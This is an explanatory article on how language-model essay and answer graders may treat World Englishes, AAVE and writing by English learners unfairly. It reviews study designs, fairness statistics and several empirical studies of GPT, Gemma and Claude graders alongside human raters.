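# Cultural and linguistic bias when language models grade writing and answers

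## What language-model graders do and what counts as bias

In automated essay scoring, a computer program marks a piece of writing. The practice dates back to 1966, when Project Essay Grade predicted essay scores from word counts, sentence lengths and punctuation. For decades, its successors worked in much the same way, with more features and better statistics. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, researchers began scoring essays with large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from enormous collections of text and can write, summarise or evaluate text of almost any kind. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*, counted three studies of LLM essay scoring from 2023, 31 from 2024 and 31 from the first eight months of 2025.

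Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024) point out in *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* that standard varieties of English, especially American English, dominate the data available for training language models. Many students write in other varieties. An LLM grader may mark down their work for its variety of English, or for an argument that does not follow Anglo-American conventions, even when the thinking is just as good.

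### How a grader arrives at a score

An LLM grader works from a text prompt. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) gives the prompt used to grade Estonian ninth-grade exam essays. It contains an instruction to grade the essay with the rubric provided (a list of criteria describing what earns each mark), the task the students had, a request for reasoning on the relevant criteria before the grade, and finally the essay itself. The rubric had nine categories, so the researchers submitted each essay nine times, once per category. How the model treats a missing article or an unfamiliar turn of phrase therefore depends only on its earlier training and the prompt.

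Some prompts also include scored examples. *Operationalizing Automated Essay Scoring* (2025) compares a zero-shot prompt, which has a rubric but no examples, with a few-shot prompt, which adds sample essays and their scores. Li and colleagues cite an experiment in which sample essays, ranging from low-scoring to high-scoring, raised ChatGPT's agreement with human raters from 0.14 to 0.53, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But if every high-scoring sample is in Standard English, the prompt also presents Standard English as part of a good answer, even if the rubric doesn't mention it.

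Prompting leaves the model itself unchanged, whereas fine-tuning adjusts its internal parameters until its scores come close to those people have already given a set of answers. *Interpretability from the Ground Up* (2025) compares the two approaches on short answers. Its prompted grader is OpenAI's GPT-4.1, given a rubric and ten sample responses for each score level. Its fine-tuned graders are smaller models such as BERT, DeBERTa and an 8-billion-parameter Llama. A fine-tuned grader could pick up bias from the particular people whose marking it learns to reproduce. If they marked dialect harshly, the model probably will too. A prompted grader isn't trained on such a set of marks, so its biases could come from the preferences it acquired in general training or from the examples in its prompt.

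Most graders score one text at a time. Others choose the better of two texts, and a program then turns many such choices into a ranking or a score. LCES, a 2025 method cited in *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), scores essays this way. The format could change how much a small bias matters. A slight preference for Standard English may disappear when scores are rounded to a six-point scale, but it can decide every forced choice between two answers of equal merit.

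An LLM judge, a model that rates or compares the outputs of other models, also often chooses between texts. In *MAGIC* (2025), LLM agents grade essays from the GRE, a test for admission to graduate school, and an LLM judge then assesses the feedback that different models wrote on those essays. LLM judges are appealing largely because they are cheap. In *Beyond Score Prediction* (2026), GPT-5.5 checked a piece of essay feedback against 166 criteria for about 12 cents.

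### Standard English, World Englishes and AAVE

Snell and Andrews, in an article on standardisation and teaching, quote a definition of standard English as the variety "codified in dictionaries, grammars, and usage handbooks". It has more than one form. An American writes "The government is discussing the bill", while a British writer may write "The government are discussing the bill", and both are standard. The Conversation's *Five things people get wrong about standard English* also mentions Scottish and Australian standards.

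World Englishes are established varieties with their own norms. The linguist Braj Kachru, who introduced the term, sorted countries into three circles, described in Purdue OWL's *World Englishes*. In the inner circle (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand), English is the main language. In the outer circle (India, Nigeria, Kenya, Singapore and others), it has a colonial history. In the expanding circle (China, Japan, Egypt and many more), people use English, but not necessarily because of a colonial history or with official status. The boundary between the outer and expanding circles is blurry. In *Norms, Models, and Identities*, Kachru counts India, Nigeria, Kenya and Singapore as providing their own norms, and China, Egypt and South Korea as depending on norms from elsewhere. Indian English, for example, has "Mohan is having two houses" where Standard English has "Mohan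 has two houses".

"I was research fellow" lacks an article that Standard English requires. Fleisig and colleagues list article omission as a feature of Indian, Kenyan, Nigerian and Jamaican English, but a learner in Beijing whose first language (L1) is Chinese might write the same words by mistake while learning Standard English. A grader, human or machine, cannot tell which it is from the sentence alone. Evidence about second-language learners therefore does not automatically apply to speakers of World Englishes, or the other way round.

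African American Vernacular English (AAVE) is a dialect of American English. APiCS Online's *Uses of the habitual marker* gives the example "She be telling people she eight", meaning "She is always telling people she is eight". Two things in this sentence look like errors to a reader who knows only Standard English. The "be" marks a habit, which Standard English expresses with a word such as "always" or "usually". The missing "is" before "eight" also follows rules. Pullum's *African American Vernacular English Is Not Standard English with Mistakes* lists ten conditions under which AAVE speakers keep the verb, including in the past tense ("I was cool"), after "I" ("I'm all right"), when it is stressed, and at the end of a phrase ("what color he is"). Someone who drops "is" and "are" at random is therefore making mistakes in AAVE. Russian, Arabic and Hungarian have comparable rules, and leaving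 the verb out is not considered careless in those languages.

This is what linguists mean when they call such varieties rule-governed. ORAAL, a University of Oregon resource on African American Language, distinguishes prescriptive grammar, the rules schools teach, from descriptive grammar, the rules speakers follow. AAVE breaks some prescriptive rules of Standard English but has a full descriptive grammar. The Linguistic Society of America's *Resolution on the Oakland "Ebonics" Issue* (1997), which followed a furious public argument over a Californian school board's plan to recognise AAVE in teaching, calls the variety "systematic and rule-governed like all natural speech varieties". It also affirms that Americans benefit from learning Standard English. A school can teach the standard without treating another variety as a broken version of it.

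There is some evidence that models handle the varieties unequally. Fleisig and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 informal messages in ten varieties of English and asked native speakers to rate the replies. They rated GPT-3.5's replies to the eight non-standard varieties as 9% worse at understanding the message and 15% more condescending than its replies to standard American and British English. Both models are now several generations old, and they were replying to messages, not grading them, so the study is a reason to test graders for bias but doesn't show that they are biased.

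### The construct decides which penalties are fair

Testing specialists call the ability that a test is supposed to measure the construct. Suppose a geometry question asks why two angles are equal, and a pupil in Singapore writes, "The triangle isosceles, so the base angles equal." Colloquial Singapore English can leave out "is" and "are"; Fleisig and colleagues record "Your parcel stuck at customs" from a text message. The pupil's reasoning is complete, so if the question is meant to measure geometry, a grader that takes off a mark for the missing verbs is measuring something else. Center for Assessment's *Evolving Expectations for Fairness in Testing* makes the same point about mathematics tests that demand a lot of reading, where the language is a barrier for some students but not others. In a test of academic English, the same sentence may fairly lose marks, because the test is meant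 to measure command of the standard written variety.

Many real tasks fall somewhere in between. A history teacher may want sound argument and clear standard prose, and use a rubric with one row for ideas and another for language. The grader can then defensibly take marks off in the language row for a missing article. If the same error also lowers the score for ideas, the grader has penalized it twice, and the second penalty is unjustified. The double penalty is visible in an analytic rubric, which scores each row separately, but not in a holistic one, which gives a single overall mark. Of the 65 studies that Li and colleagues reviewed, 37 used analytic rubrics and 26 used holistic ones. Fifty-five used language-learning tasks and only seven tested knowledge of a subject, so most research on LLM graders has looked at tasks where a penalty for grammar is easiest to defend.

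Even in a language test, someone has to choose which variety of English counts as correct. English has no official academy, and Kachru includes tests among the indirect means by which it acquires its norms. An exam board that marks down "Mohan is having two houses" helps keep the American or British form as the correct one. That choice may be reasonable for a university in Leeds, but it needs more justification in Delhi.

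Scoring bias is a difference in scores between groups that remains when the ability being measured (the construct) is equal. Newsom (2025), in course notes on psychological measurement, stresses that the distortion has to be systematic, so a grader that is erratic with everyone is unreliable rather than biased. Bias is also narrower than unfairness. *Educational Measurement Fifth Edition Chapter 14* (2026), part of a handbook for the testing profession, treats the absence of measurement bias as one view of fairness among several, alongside equitable treatment during the test and access to the construct. For example, a student whose school never taught essay writing may receive an accurate low mark and still have a legitimate complaint.

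Average scores alone cannot show whether a grader is biased against a group. If one group has had two more years of English teaching than another, an accurate grader of English will give it a higher average, and removing that gap would make the scores less accurate. A biased grader can also produce equal averages, for example by taking half a point off every essay from a group whose essays are half a point better.

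### Measuring agreement and difference

Researchers usually judge a grader by how closely it matches human raters, and the commonest measure is quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), which 40 of the 65 studies in Li and colleagues' review reported. It compares the disagreements that occurred with those that chance would produce:

QWK = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼ Oᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼ Eᵢⱼ), where wᵢⱼ = (i − j)²

Here Oᵢⱼ is the number of essays to which the human gave score i and the model score j. Eᵢⱼ is the number expected if each had assigned their usual mix of scores at random. Because the weight is squared, a three-point difference counts nine times as much as a one-point difference. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis of 890 such values from LLM scoring of children's short answers, notes that comparisons with human raters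 effectively turn QWK into a measure of accuracy. Li and colleagues found typical values between 0.30 and 0.80 for essays, though mostly with GPT-4 and GPT-3.5.

QWK measures how well two graders agree over a whole set of essays. Researchers measure differences between groups with the standardised mean difference (SMD), which is one mean score minus another, divided by the standard deviation. The standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely scores spread. A gap of 0.4 points on a test with a standard deviation of 0.8 is an SMD of 0.5. Dividing by the standard deviation lets an analyst compare a gap on a six-point essay scale with one on a hundred-point exam. Testing organisations set thresholds for both measures when they check graders in use.

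Severity, a general tendency to score lower than other graders do, is easy to mistake for bias. A grader that gives everyone half a point less doesn't change the gap between groups. Severity affects that gap only if the grader marks one group and not the other, for example if a model grades one school's essays and teachers grade another's.

Score compression is a tendency to pull scores towards the middle of the scale. For example, a grader might halve every essay's distance from 3.5 on a six-point scale, so that a 5.5 becomes a 4.5 and a 1.5 becomes a 2.5. A group whose human scores average 4.5 would then drop to 4.0, and a group that averages 2.5 would rise to 3.0, which could look like bias against the first group and in favour of the second. Yet any two essays with the same human score would receive the same model score, whoever wrote them. Compression is a defect, but it is not scoring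 bias, and researchers cannot distinguish the two by comparing only group averages.

### How high agreement can hide bias

Suppose human scores have a standard deviation of 1, and a model copies them exactly except that it adds 0.15 for half of the writers and subtracts 0.15 for the other half. Both halves have the same average human score, so if the human scores are right, the resulting gap of 0.3 is entirely scoring bias.

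The gap is 0.30 standard deviations (an SMD of 0.30). The shifts add 0.15² = 0.0225 to the variance of the model's scores, raising it from 1 to 1.0225, so their correlation with the human scores is still 1/√1.0225, or about 0.99. QWK, in its equivalent form for continuous scores, is also about 0.99, and by the field's usual standards this would be an excellent grader.

The writers would still notice the difference. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and everyone above a cutoff wins a scholarship. If 10% of each half would win one based on the human scores, about 13% of the favoured half and about 8% of the other half would win one based on the model's scores.

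The correlation stays high because it depends on the size of the differences between the model's scores and the human scores, regardless of who receives them. A grader that added random errors with a standard deviation of 0.15 to everybody's score would have the same correlation of 0.99 and no bias. Lower correlations leave room for much larger biases. Shifts of 0.75 in each direction, which open a gap of 1.5 standard deviations, would still leave a correlation of 0.80, the top of the range that Li and colleagues call typical. Most disagreement between models and people is probably random, so a correlation of 0.80 is not a sign of bias on that scale, but it cannot rule it out. Detecting such a bias requires breaking the scores down by group.

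### What each study design holds constant

Researchers can't measure a writer's true ability directly, so every study of scoring bias has to hold something else equal. One option is the human score. Researchers take real essays that people gave the same mark and check whether the model's marks differ by the writer's group. This is the most realistic design, but it depends entirely on the human scores. If the human raters marked down dialect, a model that copies them will look unbiased.

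Matched rewriting holds the content constant instead. Researchers have the model score two versions of one answer, such as one in Standard English and one in Indian English, that should differ only in language. This method doesn't rely on a human mark, but it does rely on the rewriting being accurate. The rewriting may lose part of the argument or break the rules of the variety it is supposed to represent, as when a program tries to produce AAVE by deleting every "is".

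Researchers can also keep the text identical and change only what the prompt says about the writer, such as a name, nationality or first language. Any consistent difference in score must then come from that label. This is the cleanest comparison, but it cannot show how a model responds to dialect, such as "She be telling people she eight", because both versions contain the same words.

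## Comparing model scores with human scores on real essays

ETS, which runs the Test of English as a Foreign Language (TOEFL), has released 12,100 TOEFL essays from 2006 and 2007 for research, with 1,100 by speakers of each of 11 first languages. In *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, Gayed (2026) fine-tuned Gemma-3-27B, a Google model whose parameters anyone can download, on 480 other TOEFL essays and their human scores. Gayed then used the model to score all 12,100 essays. The 480 essays answered two questions that are not among the eight in the larger collection.

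At least two trained raters had marked each essay from 1 to 5. The public collection replaces these scores with three bands: low (1.0 to 2.0), medium (2.5 to 3.5) and high (4.0 to 5.0). The model scored in half-point steps, and Gayed sorted its scores into the same bands. The model's band matched the human one for 77.8% of essays, with a QWK of 0.702, which is decent agreement by the field's usual standards. Only two essays were two bands apart, and agreement was similar on all eight questions.

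### Gaps between first languages

The 11 groups differ a lot in how well they write English. Human raters put 61% of the German speakers' essays in the high band, but only 17% of the Japanese speakers' essays. Gayed therefore compared essays within each band. In every band, the model gave higher scores to essays by speakers of four European languages (French, German, Italian and Spanish) than to essays by speakers of Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The gap was 0.33 points among medium essays, 0.30 among high ones and 0.21 among low ones. The model scores in half-point steps, so a gap of 0.33 is equivalent to two out of three essays in the European-language group receiving an extra step.

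The table gives the offset for each language, which is how far its essays scored above or below the average for their band, in standard deviations. It also gives the share of essays that human raters placed in the high band and the number of essays in the fine-tuning set.

| First language | Offset | Human-rated high | Fine-tuning essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | +0.55 | 61.2% | 26 |
| French | +0.32 | 41.8% | 23 |
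| Hindi | +0.29 | 58.4% | 13 |
| Spanish | +0.11 | 41.6% | 52 |
| Italian | −0.01 | 28.5% | 5 |
| Turkish | −0.01 | 35.8% | 9 |
| Telugu | −0.10 | 31.5% | 7 |
| Chinese | −0.23 | 25.0% | 83 |
| Arabic | −0.24 | 18.1% | 30 |
| Japanese | −0.34 | 17.1% | 50 |
| Korean | −0.34 | 23.0% | 56 |

Hindi speakers did almost as well as French speakers, and Italian speakers did no better than Turkish speakers, so this isn't simply a European advantage. The results don't support a general claim about Indian writers either, because the offsets for Hindi and Telugu, both Indian languages, have opposite signs.

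Human raters put 321 European essays in the low band. The model kept 155 of them there (48.3%), moved 164 up to medium and moved two up to high. Of the 500 East Asian essays in the low band, it kept 330 (66.0%) and moved 170 up to medium. An essay that human raters considered weak was therefore more likely to be placed in a higher band by the model if its writer spoke a European language. But the rates varied within regions, and the model kept nearly the same share of low-band Italian essays (54%) as Chinese ones (57%).

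In the high band, the same tendency gives East Asian writers lower scores than they received from human raters. The model agreed with the high rating for 85.6% of German essays but only 51.6% of Japanese ones, and it rated the rest medium. The model is more accurate on East Asian essays in the low band and less accurate on them in the high band, but someone who looked only at accuracy might miss that both results come from lower scores.

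### Real differences or bias?

The offsets don't rise with the number of fine-tuning essays, as they should if the model gave higher scores to groups it had seen more often. Korean and Spanish speakers wrote nearly the same number of these essays, but their offsets have opposite signs. Chinese speakers wrote the most and still have a negative offset. Across the 11 languages, the correlation between essay count and offset is −0.43, which could easily be chance with so few languages (p = 0.183).

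Gayed concludes that the make-up of the fine-tuning data doesn't account for the offsets. This is convincing for the number of essays, but it doesn't rule out an effect from their scores. If most of the Korean speakers' essays in the fine-tuning set had low scores, the model may have learned to associate features of their English with low scores, which counting the essays wouldn't reveal.

Gayed considers two explanations for the offsets and says the data cannot fully separate them. The first is that the bands are too wide. A 4.0 and a 5.0 are both "high", so if German speakers' essays cluster near the top of the band and Japanese speakers' near the bottom, an accurate grader would score the German speakers higher. The second is scoring bias, meaning that the model responds to features linked to a first language, such as sentence structure, organisation or typical errors, in ways the TOEFL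 rubric doesn't intend.

Gayed's figures support the first explanation more strongly than the paper suggests. Across the 11 languages, the offsets have a rank correlation of about 0.96 with the share of high-band essays. Wide bands would produce this pattern, because a group with many essays in the high band probably also has many near the top of the medium band. They would also explain why Hindi speakers are an exception to a European advantage, since Hindi speakers had the second-highest share of high-band essays.

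However, the width of the bands probably can't explain the whole gap. Suppose that human scores in each region follow a bell curve that matches the region's actual shares of low, medium and high essays. The average European essay would then be better than the average East Asian essay in the same band by only about 0.02 points in the low band, 0.1 in the medium band and 0.1 to 0.2 in the high band. The gaps in the model's scores were 0.21, 0.33 and 0.30. This calculation is rough, and random error in the human marking would explain some of the remaining difference, but bias may also contribute. The original half-point ETS scores, or a second human rating of some of the essays, would largely settle the question.

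One other model provides similar evidence. Liu, Qi and Lu (2025), in *Enhancing GPT-based Automated Essay Scoring*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 2,640 essays from the same TOEFL collection and tested it on 880 others, 220 each by speakers of Chinese, French, German and Spanish. According to Gayed, the model scored all four groups more leniently than the human raters did, and was most lenient towards German speakers, with an SMD of +0.29. This SMD compares the model's scores with the human scores for one group, whereas the usual fairness comparison is between two groups. The model also rated all four low-band essays by German speakers as medium, and it met ETS's reliability thresholds only for Spanish speakers.

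Score compression probably doesn't explain the German result. German speakers have the highest human scores of the four groups in the collection, so compression should have lowered their model scores. But Liu, Qi and Lu did not compare groups within bands. Their model had also trained on essays from the same four groups and eight questions, so some of the differences may come from which essays were in its training set.

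Gayed takes the agreement between two models from different companies as a sign that the effect comes from the writing and not from a quirk of one model. That is plausible, but the two results are not fully independent, because both models learned from human scores of TOEFL essays and were tested against the same collection. If ETS raters scored German speakers slightly too low in 2006 and 2007, both models' scores for those speakers could appear too high.

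### GPT-4o and American school essays

In 2024, ETS researchers Matt Johnson and Mo Zhang had GPT-4o score 13,121 argumentative essays by American students in grades 8 to 12. GPT-4o used the same six-point scoring guide as the human raters, without any sample essays. Neither the model nor the raters knew the students' race or ethnicity. The figures here come from an unpublished draft described by The Hechinger Report, an education news organisation. Johnson and Zhang (2024) also covered the subject in a journal article, *Examining the Responsible Use of Zero-Shot AI Approaches to Scoring Essays*.

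GPT-4o graded students in every group more severely than the human raters did, giving an average score of 2.8 compared with their 3.7. The gap was largest for Asian American students, who averaged 4.3 from the human raters and 3.2 from GPT-4o. Their scores dropped by about 1.1 points, compared with about 0.9 for white, Black and Hispanic students. Johnson and Zhang wrote that this difference "doesn't seem fair".

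The extra drop could also come from score compression. Asian American students were the strongest writers in the study, and compression takes most from the students at the top. Their human average was 0.6 points above the overall average, and their GPT-4o average was 0.4 points above it. A grader that kept two thirds of every essay's distance from the average would produce exactly this result:

GPT-4o score = 2.8 + ⅔ × (human score − 3.7)

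A human average of 4.3 becomes 2.8 + ⅔ × 0.6 = 3.2. The formula includes nothing about the student's ethnicity or English.

There is good evidence that GPT-4o compressed scores at the top. Human raters gave 732 sixes, and GPT-4o gave only three. It also gave a 3 to 1,221 essays that human raters had given a 5. Under the formula, a 5 becomes about 3.7 and a 6 becomes about 4.3, so top marks would almost disappear. The Hechinger Report raised the possibility that many Asian American students were affected because GPT-4o rarely gave perfect scores.

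None of this proves that compression explains the whole gap. If it does, the group whose scores drop most isn't necessarily the one the grader treats unfairly. Under the formula, a group with a below-average human score should lose less than 0.9 points. A reader calculated in a comment below the article that GPT-4o's average for Black and Hispanic students was 73% of the human average. If they lost 0.9 points, their human average was about 3.3, for which the formula gives a loss of only 0.8. GPT-4o may therefore have been slightly too harsh on Black and Hispanic students, but a difference of 0.1 points is too small to rely on when the figures are this rounded.

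Comparing students with equal human scores would show whether compression explains the gaps. If Asian American students whose essays earned a 5 from human raters got lower GPT-4o scores than other students with a 5, compression could not be the reason. The draft's table adjusts the gaps for randomness in the human ratings, but that adjustment doesn't address compression.

Earlier graders have also erred in the other direction. The Hechinger Report mentions a 2012 study in which e-rater, an older ETS system, tended to give TOEFL essays from Korea, China, Taiwan and Hong Kong higher scores than human raters did. One suggested reason is that some students had memorised well-structured paragraphs, which human raters noticed were off-topic. A grader based on BERT, a language model from before ChatGPT, also scored Asian American students' answers on a reading test higher than people did. A finding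 about one grader is therefore weak evidence of how another will treat the same group.

### A different result with sample essays

Burleigh, Holmes and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Limitations and Bias in ChatGPT Essay Scores*, also tested GPT-4o and reached a more reassuring conclusion. They work with the Learning Agency, which helped assemble ASAP 2.0, a collection of about 24,000 argumentative essays by American middle and high school students. They had GPT-4o score about 5,200 of these essays, which had been kept out of the public dataset so that the model couldn't have seen them in training.

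The differences between GPT-4o's average score and the human average were small or negligible for every group. Burleigh and colleagues describe the bias as minimal and consider compression of the scores the bigger problem. GPT-4o gave mostly 3s and 4s, and no 6s.

The severity seen in the ETS study largely disappeared in the study by Burleigh and colleagues, and the prompt may explain why. They gave GPT-4o a sample essay for each score and the percentage of essays that had received it (0.61% for a 6), which makes it much easier for a model to match the overall average. The two studies also used different essays, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the prompt. Still, the drop of almost a point in the ETS study is clearly not a fixed property of GPT-4o.

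Neither team's published averages show whether GPT-4o treated equally good essays equally. Compression can make unbiased scoring look biased, but it can also hide a real bias. Suppose human raters give a group an average of 2.5, compression raises it by 0.2, and the model also takes 0.2 off every essay from that group. The two averages match, but the group's essays score 0.2 points lower than equally good essays by other students. Burleigh and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest comparing Black and Asian students whose work is equally good.

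GPT-4o scored Asian and Pacific Islander students higher than Black students, with a standardized mean difference (SMD) of 0.71. Human raters did too, so the gap in GPT-4o's scores doesn't by itself show that the model added to the human gap. Comparing the SMD in the two sets of scores would be more useful than comparing averages. If a grader compresses scores by shrinking every distance from the middle by a third, the standard deviation also shrinks by a third and the SMD stays the same. A larger SMD in the model's scores would therefore suggest a cause other than compression.

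Burleigh and colleagues treated gaps as practically important only if the SMD was at least 0.5, so the gap of 0.34 between English learners and other students didn't count. That cutoff is lenient for a fairness test. Most of the gap may reflect real differences in writing, but if it were all bias, it would be enough to change who gets a scholarship or a place on a course.

### English learners in American schools

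American schools classify some students as English learners, meaning they are still learning the language and may need support. The category includes students with many different first languages, but schools record it routinely, so researchers can use it to compare groups.

In *Can AI Provide Useful Holistic Essay Scoring?*, Tate, Steiss and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3.5 to score three sets of secondary-school essays. Two sets included enough English learners to analyse separately: history essays from Southern California, and a random sample from PERSUADE 2.0, the collection Johnson and Zhang used. The average scores were as follows.

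| Essays | Students | Human | GPT-3.5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | 65 English learners | 2.47 | 2.62 | +0.15 |
| History | 428 others | 3.27 | 3.56 | +0.29 |
| PERSUADE 2.0 | 84 English learners | 2.82 | 2.90 | +0.08 |
| PERSUADE 2.0 | 865 others | 3.43 | 3.40 | −0.03 |

GPT-3.5 gave the history essays higher scores than humans did, but English learners gained less from this than other students. On the PERSUADE essays, English learners did slightly better than the others relative to their human scores. GPT-3.5's scores on those essays were less spread out than the human ones (a standard deviation of 0.94 instead of 1.20), which may have helped English learners because their average human score was lower. On the history essays, the two spreads were almost the same.

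Tate and colleagues tested all three sets of essays together and found that switching from human raters to GPT-3.5 changed the gap between English learners and other students by only 0.03 points, which was not statistically significant. They see "no clear harm to English learners". But the estimate is very uncertain because it rests on three sets of essays and few English learners. With a standard error of 0.12 and so few sets, the 95% confidence interval runs from about half a point against English learners to half a point in their favour, so the result is compatible with either no bias or serious bias.

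GPT-3.5 agreed less closely with human raters on English learners' essays than on other students' essays. Tate and colleagues measured agreement with a weighted kappa, a close relative of QWK. It was 0.40 for English learners and 0.51 for other students on the history essays, and 0.43 and 0.52 on the PERSUADE essays. Two human raters agreed with each other about equally well on both groups (0.81 and 0.82). When Tate and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-4 on all the essays, agreement rose to 0.58 for other students but was only 0.37 for English learners.

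English learners were therefore getting less dependable marks, which is a good reason not to use these models for important decisions about them. But the marks weren't necessarily too low, because marks that are too high reduce QWK just as marks that are too low do. QWK also tends to be lower when a group's human scores are close together. In Gayed's study, German speakers had the lowest QWK of all 11 groups (0.531), although the model favoured them most.

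Huang and Wilson (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Automated Essay Scoring*, tested later models and, unlike the other American studies, compared English learners with other students after controlling for the human score. Third and fourth graders wrote the 541 essays, which were about national parks or crabs. Human raters scored each essay from 1 to 5 on six traits, such as organisation and word choice, and added up the scores. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 did the same, as did PEG, the modern version of Project Essay Grade. The fairness analysis used the models' best prompt, which included five scored sample essays.

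When Huang and Wilson controlled for the human score, being an English learner helped to explain the errors of all three language models. It accounted for 1.0% of the variation in GPT-4o's errors on the total score, 0.9% in Gemini's and 1.6% in Claude's. PEG's errors did not differ significantly for English learners in this analysis. Without the control, the language models had looked fairer than PEG, because only PEG's errors were significantly larger for English learners.

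These effects are small, and their direction isn't clear. Huang and Wilson describe the outcome as the absolute difference between the model's score and the human score, which is the same whether an essay gets two points too many or two too few. The models scored English learners differently from other students with the same human score, but not necessarily lower. GPT-4o's scores for the development of ideas also showed this difference. A child's grammar shouldn't count there, so the difference would matter a great deal if it meant lower scores for English learners.

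Newer models have since replaced all three. Better models may agree more closely with human raters and still treat groups differently, so a school can't learn much about a current grader from these results until researchers repeat the tests with newer models.

### When the human scores are wrong

All of these studies use human scores as the standard, and human scores contain random error. *Augmenting AI Scoring of Essays with GPT-Generated Responses* (Zhang, Badola and colleagues, 2026) cites a QWK of 0.745 between two raters for PERSUADE 2.0. Random error matters even if the raters are completely fair. Suppose that a quarter of the variation in human scores is chance, and that one group's essays are really a point better on average than another's. A 4 from the weaker group is then more likely to be lucky than a 4 from the stronger group. Among essays with the same human score, the stronger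 group's would really be better by an average of 0.25 points, a quarter of the one-point difference.

An unbiased grader would score the stronger group higher because of this difference in quality, and so appear to favour it. In Gayed's study, the European and East Asian averages are roughly half a point apart, so random error of this size would add about 0.1 points to the gap within each band. This error and the width of the bands could together account for around half of the gaps Gayed found, and perhaps more. The same problem affects Huang and Wilson's comparison if the English learners in their study were weaker writers on average.

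Having more people mark each essay would reduce random error, but it would not remove a bias that the raters share. Tate and colleagues cite earlier research in which a writer's English proficiency biased human scores. If raters give essays in AAVE half a point less than they deserve, a model that copies this bias will look fair, while a model that marks the essays correctly will score them half a point higher and appear to favour AAVE.

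Correcting a model's scores with human ones could then make them more biased. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) recommends measuring how far a model's scores deviate from human scores on a small set of essays, then adjusting for the difference. This is a sensible way to correct a model that grades too harshly or too leniently. But if the raters had marked one group unfairly, adjusting each group's scores separately would build the raters' bias into the model's scores.

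Some of Gayed's offsets may also be mistakes by the human raters, who were perhaps too hard on German speakers or too generous to Korean speakers. The two essays on which the model and the raters differed by two bands show how hard it can be to tell. Both were by French speakers, and the raters gave them low scores and the model gave them high ones. Gayed read them and found the high scores defensible, but both texts break off mid-sentence. The students may not have finished, or the endings may be missing from the collection.

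Perfect human scores would solve these problems, but they still wouldn't show which features of an essay affected a model's score. Essays by Korean and German speakers can differ in grammar, vocabulary, length, organisation and choice of examples all at once. If a model scored equally good essays from the two groups differently, any of these differences could be the cause.

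## Scoring the same answer in different Englishes

Matched rewriting scores two versions of the same answer, which removes most of the differences found between essays by different writers. The method is older than LLM graders, and an early experiment with human raters matters here because studies of LLM graders usually treat human scores as the standard.

### Human raters and AAVE

The Regents' Writing Exam was a one-hour essay that students at Georgia's public universities had to pass to continue their studies. In 1974, 37% of students at the state's three predominantly Black colleges passed, compared with 71.4% across the university system. Critics called the exam discriminatory, and a defender replied that it revealed weaknesses the colleges should correct. The pass rates could not settle the argument because they reflect both the quality of the essays and the raters' reactions to dialect.

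In *Linguistic Discrimination in Writing Assessment*, Johnson and VanBrackle (2012) took three old exam essays (one had failed, one had passed and one had earned a high pass) and corrected all the surface errors. They then made three versions of each by inserting eight features typical of AAVE, eight errors typical of English learners, or eight errors typical of Standard English speakers. The AAVE versions included phrases such as "There no one solution" and "my brother friends", the learner versions included "You should this time use wisely", and the Standard English versions included comma splices and misspellings such as "distraktions".

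The exam's administrator added the nine essays to the normal online marking, so the raters didn't know they were part of a study. After Johnson and VanBrackle removed repeat ratings by the same person, they had 358 ratings, or about 40 per version. The table compares the AAVE version's odds of failing with those of the other two versions of the same essay.

| Original result | Odds compared with learner errors | Odds compared with Standard English errors |
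|---|---|---|
| Fail | 4.2 times | about 2 times |
| Pass | 7.6 times | 6.1 times |
| High pass | 4.2 times | 9.1 times |

The "about 2" follows from two other ratios in the study. Johnson and VanBrackle do not list that difference as statistically significant, but they do list the other five.

Odds are the number of failing ratings divided by the number of passing ones, so multiplying the odds by 9.1 doesn't make an essay nine times as likely to fail. Suppose 10% of raters fail the version with Standard English errors. The odds are 1 to 9, and multiplying them by 9.1 gives about 1 to 1, so about half of the raters would fail the AAVE version. An essay needed a pass from two of its three raters. If the raters judged independently, the chance of failing the exam would be about 3% with the Standard English errors and about 50% with AAVE.

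The AAVE features also outweighed large differences in writing quality. When both essays contained Standard English errors, the odds of failing were 7.5 times as high for the essay that had originally failed as for the one that had earned a high pass. Eight AAVE features multiplied the better essay's odds of failing by 9.1, making it slightly more likely to fail than the weaker essay with Standard English errors.

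The exam's scoring guide may explain part of this. It allows a failing mark for "several serious grammatical errors" or for "numerous mechanical errors", which suggests that grammar counts for more than spelling and punctuation. Most of the AAVE features were grammatical, while many of the Standard English errors were misspellings or misplaced commas. Another of the Standard English errors was ending a sentence with a preposition, which many readers wouldn't consider an error.

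The comparison with learner errors is fairer, because most of those also involved grammar, and some made the sentence harder to follow than any of the AAVE features did. Raters still treated the AAVE versions much more harshly. Johnson and VanBrackle suggest that raters excuse people who are still learning English but see AAVE as carelessness by native speakers. That is plausible, but they didn't interview the raters, and the earlier studies they cite disagree about whether raters are lenient towards learners.

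The exam measured competence in written English, so some penalty for non-standard grammar may have been legitimate. It is much harder to justify a larger penalty for AAVE than for the same number of equally serious learner errors.

### GPT-4 and AAVE essays

Jaclyn Ocumpaugh and colleagues tested GPT-4 for a similar bias in two studies from 2025. *Nonstandard English and the Automated Scoring of Open-Ended Math Problems* (Siedahmed, Kodwani and colleagues, 2025), which Ocumpaugh co-wrote, summarises the results but gives no figures. GPT-4's scores were slightly less biased than human raters' scores. It was worse at feedback, partly because it misidentified parts of speech, so it could have given a student a wrong explanation of a sentence that follows the rules of AAVE.

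The results depended on temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. At low temperatures, GPT-4 consistently scored poor essays below good essays with AAVE features. Low temperatures didn't help it identify parts of speech. Higher temperatures improved the feedback, but it still focused too much on sentences containing AAVE.

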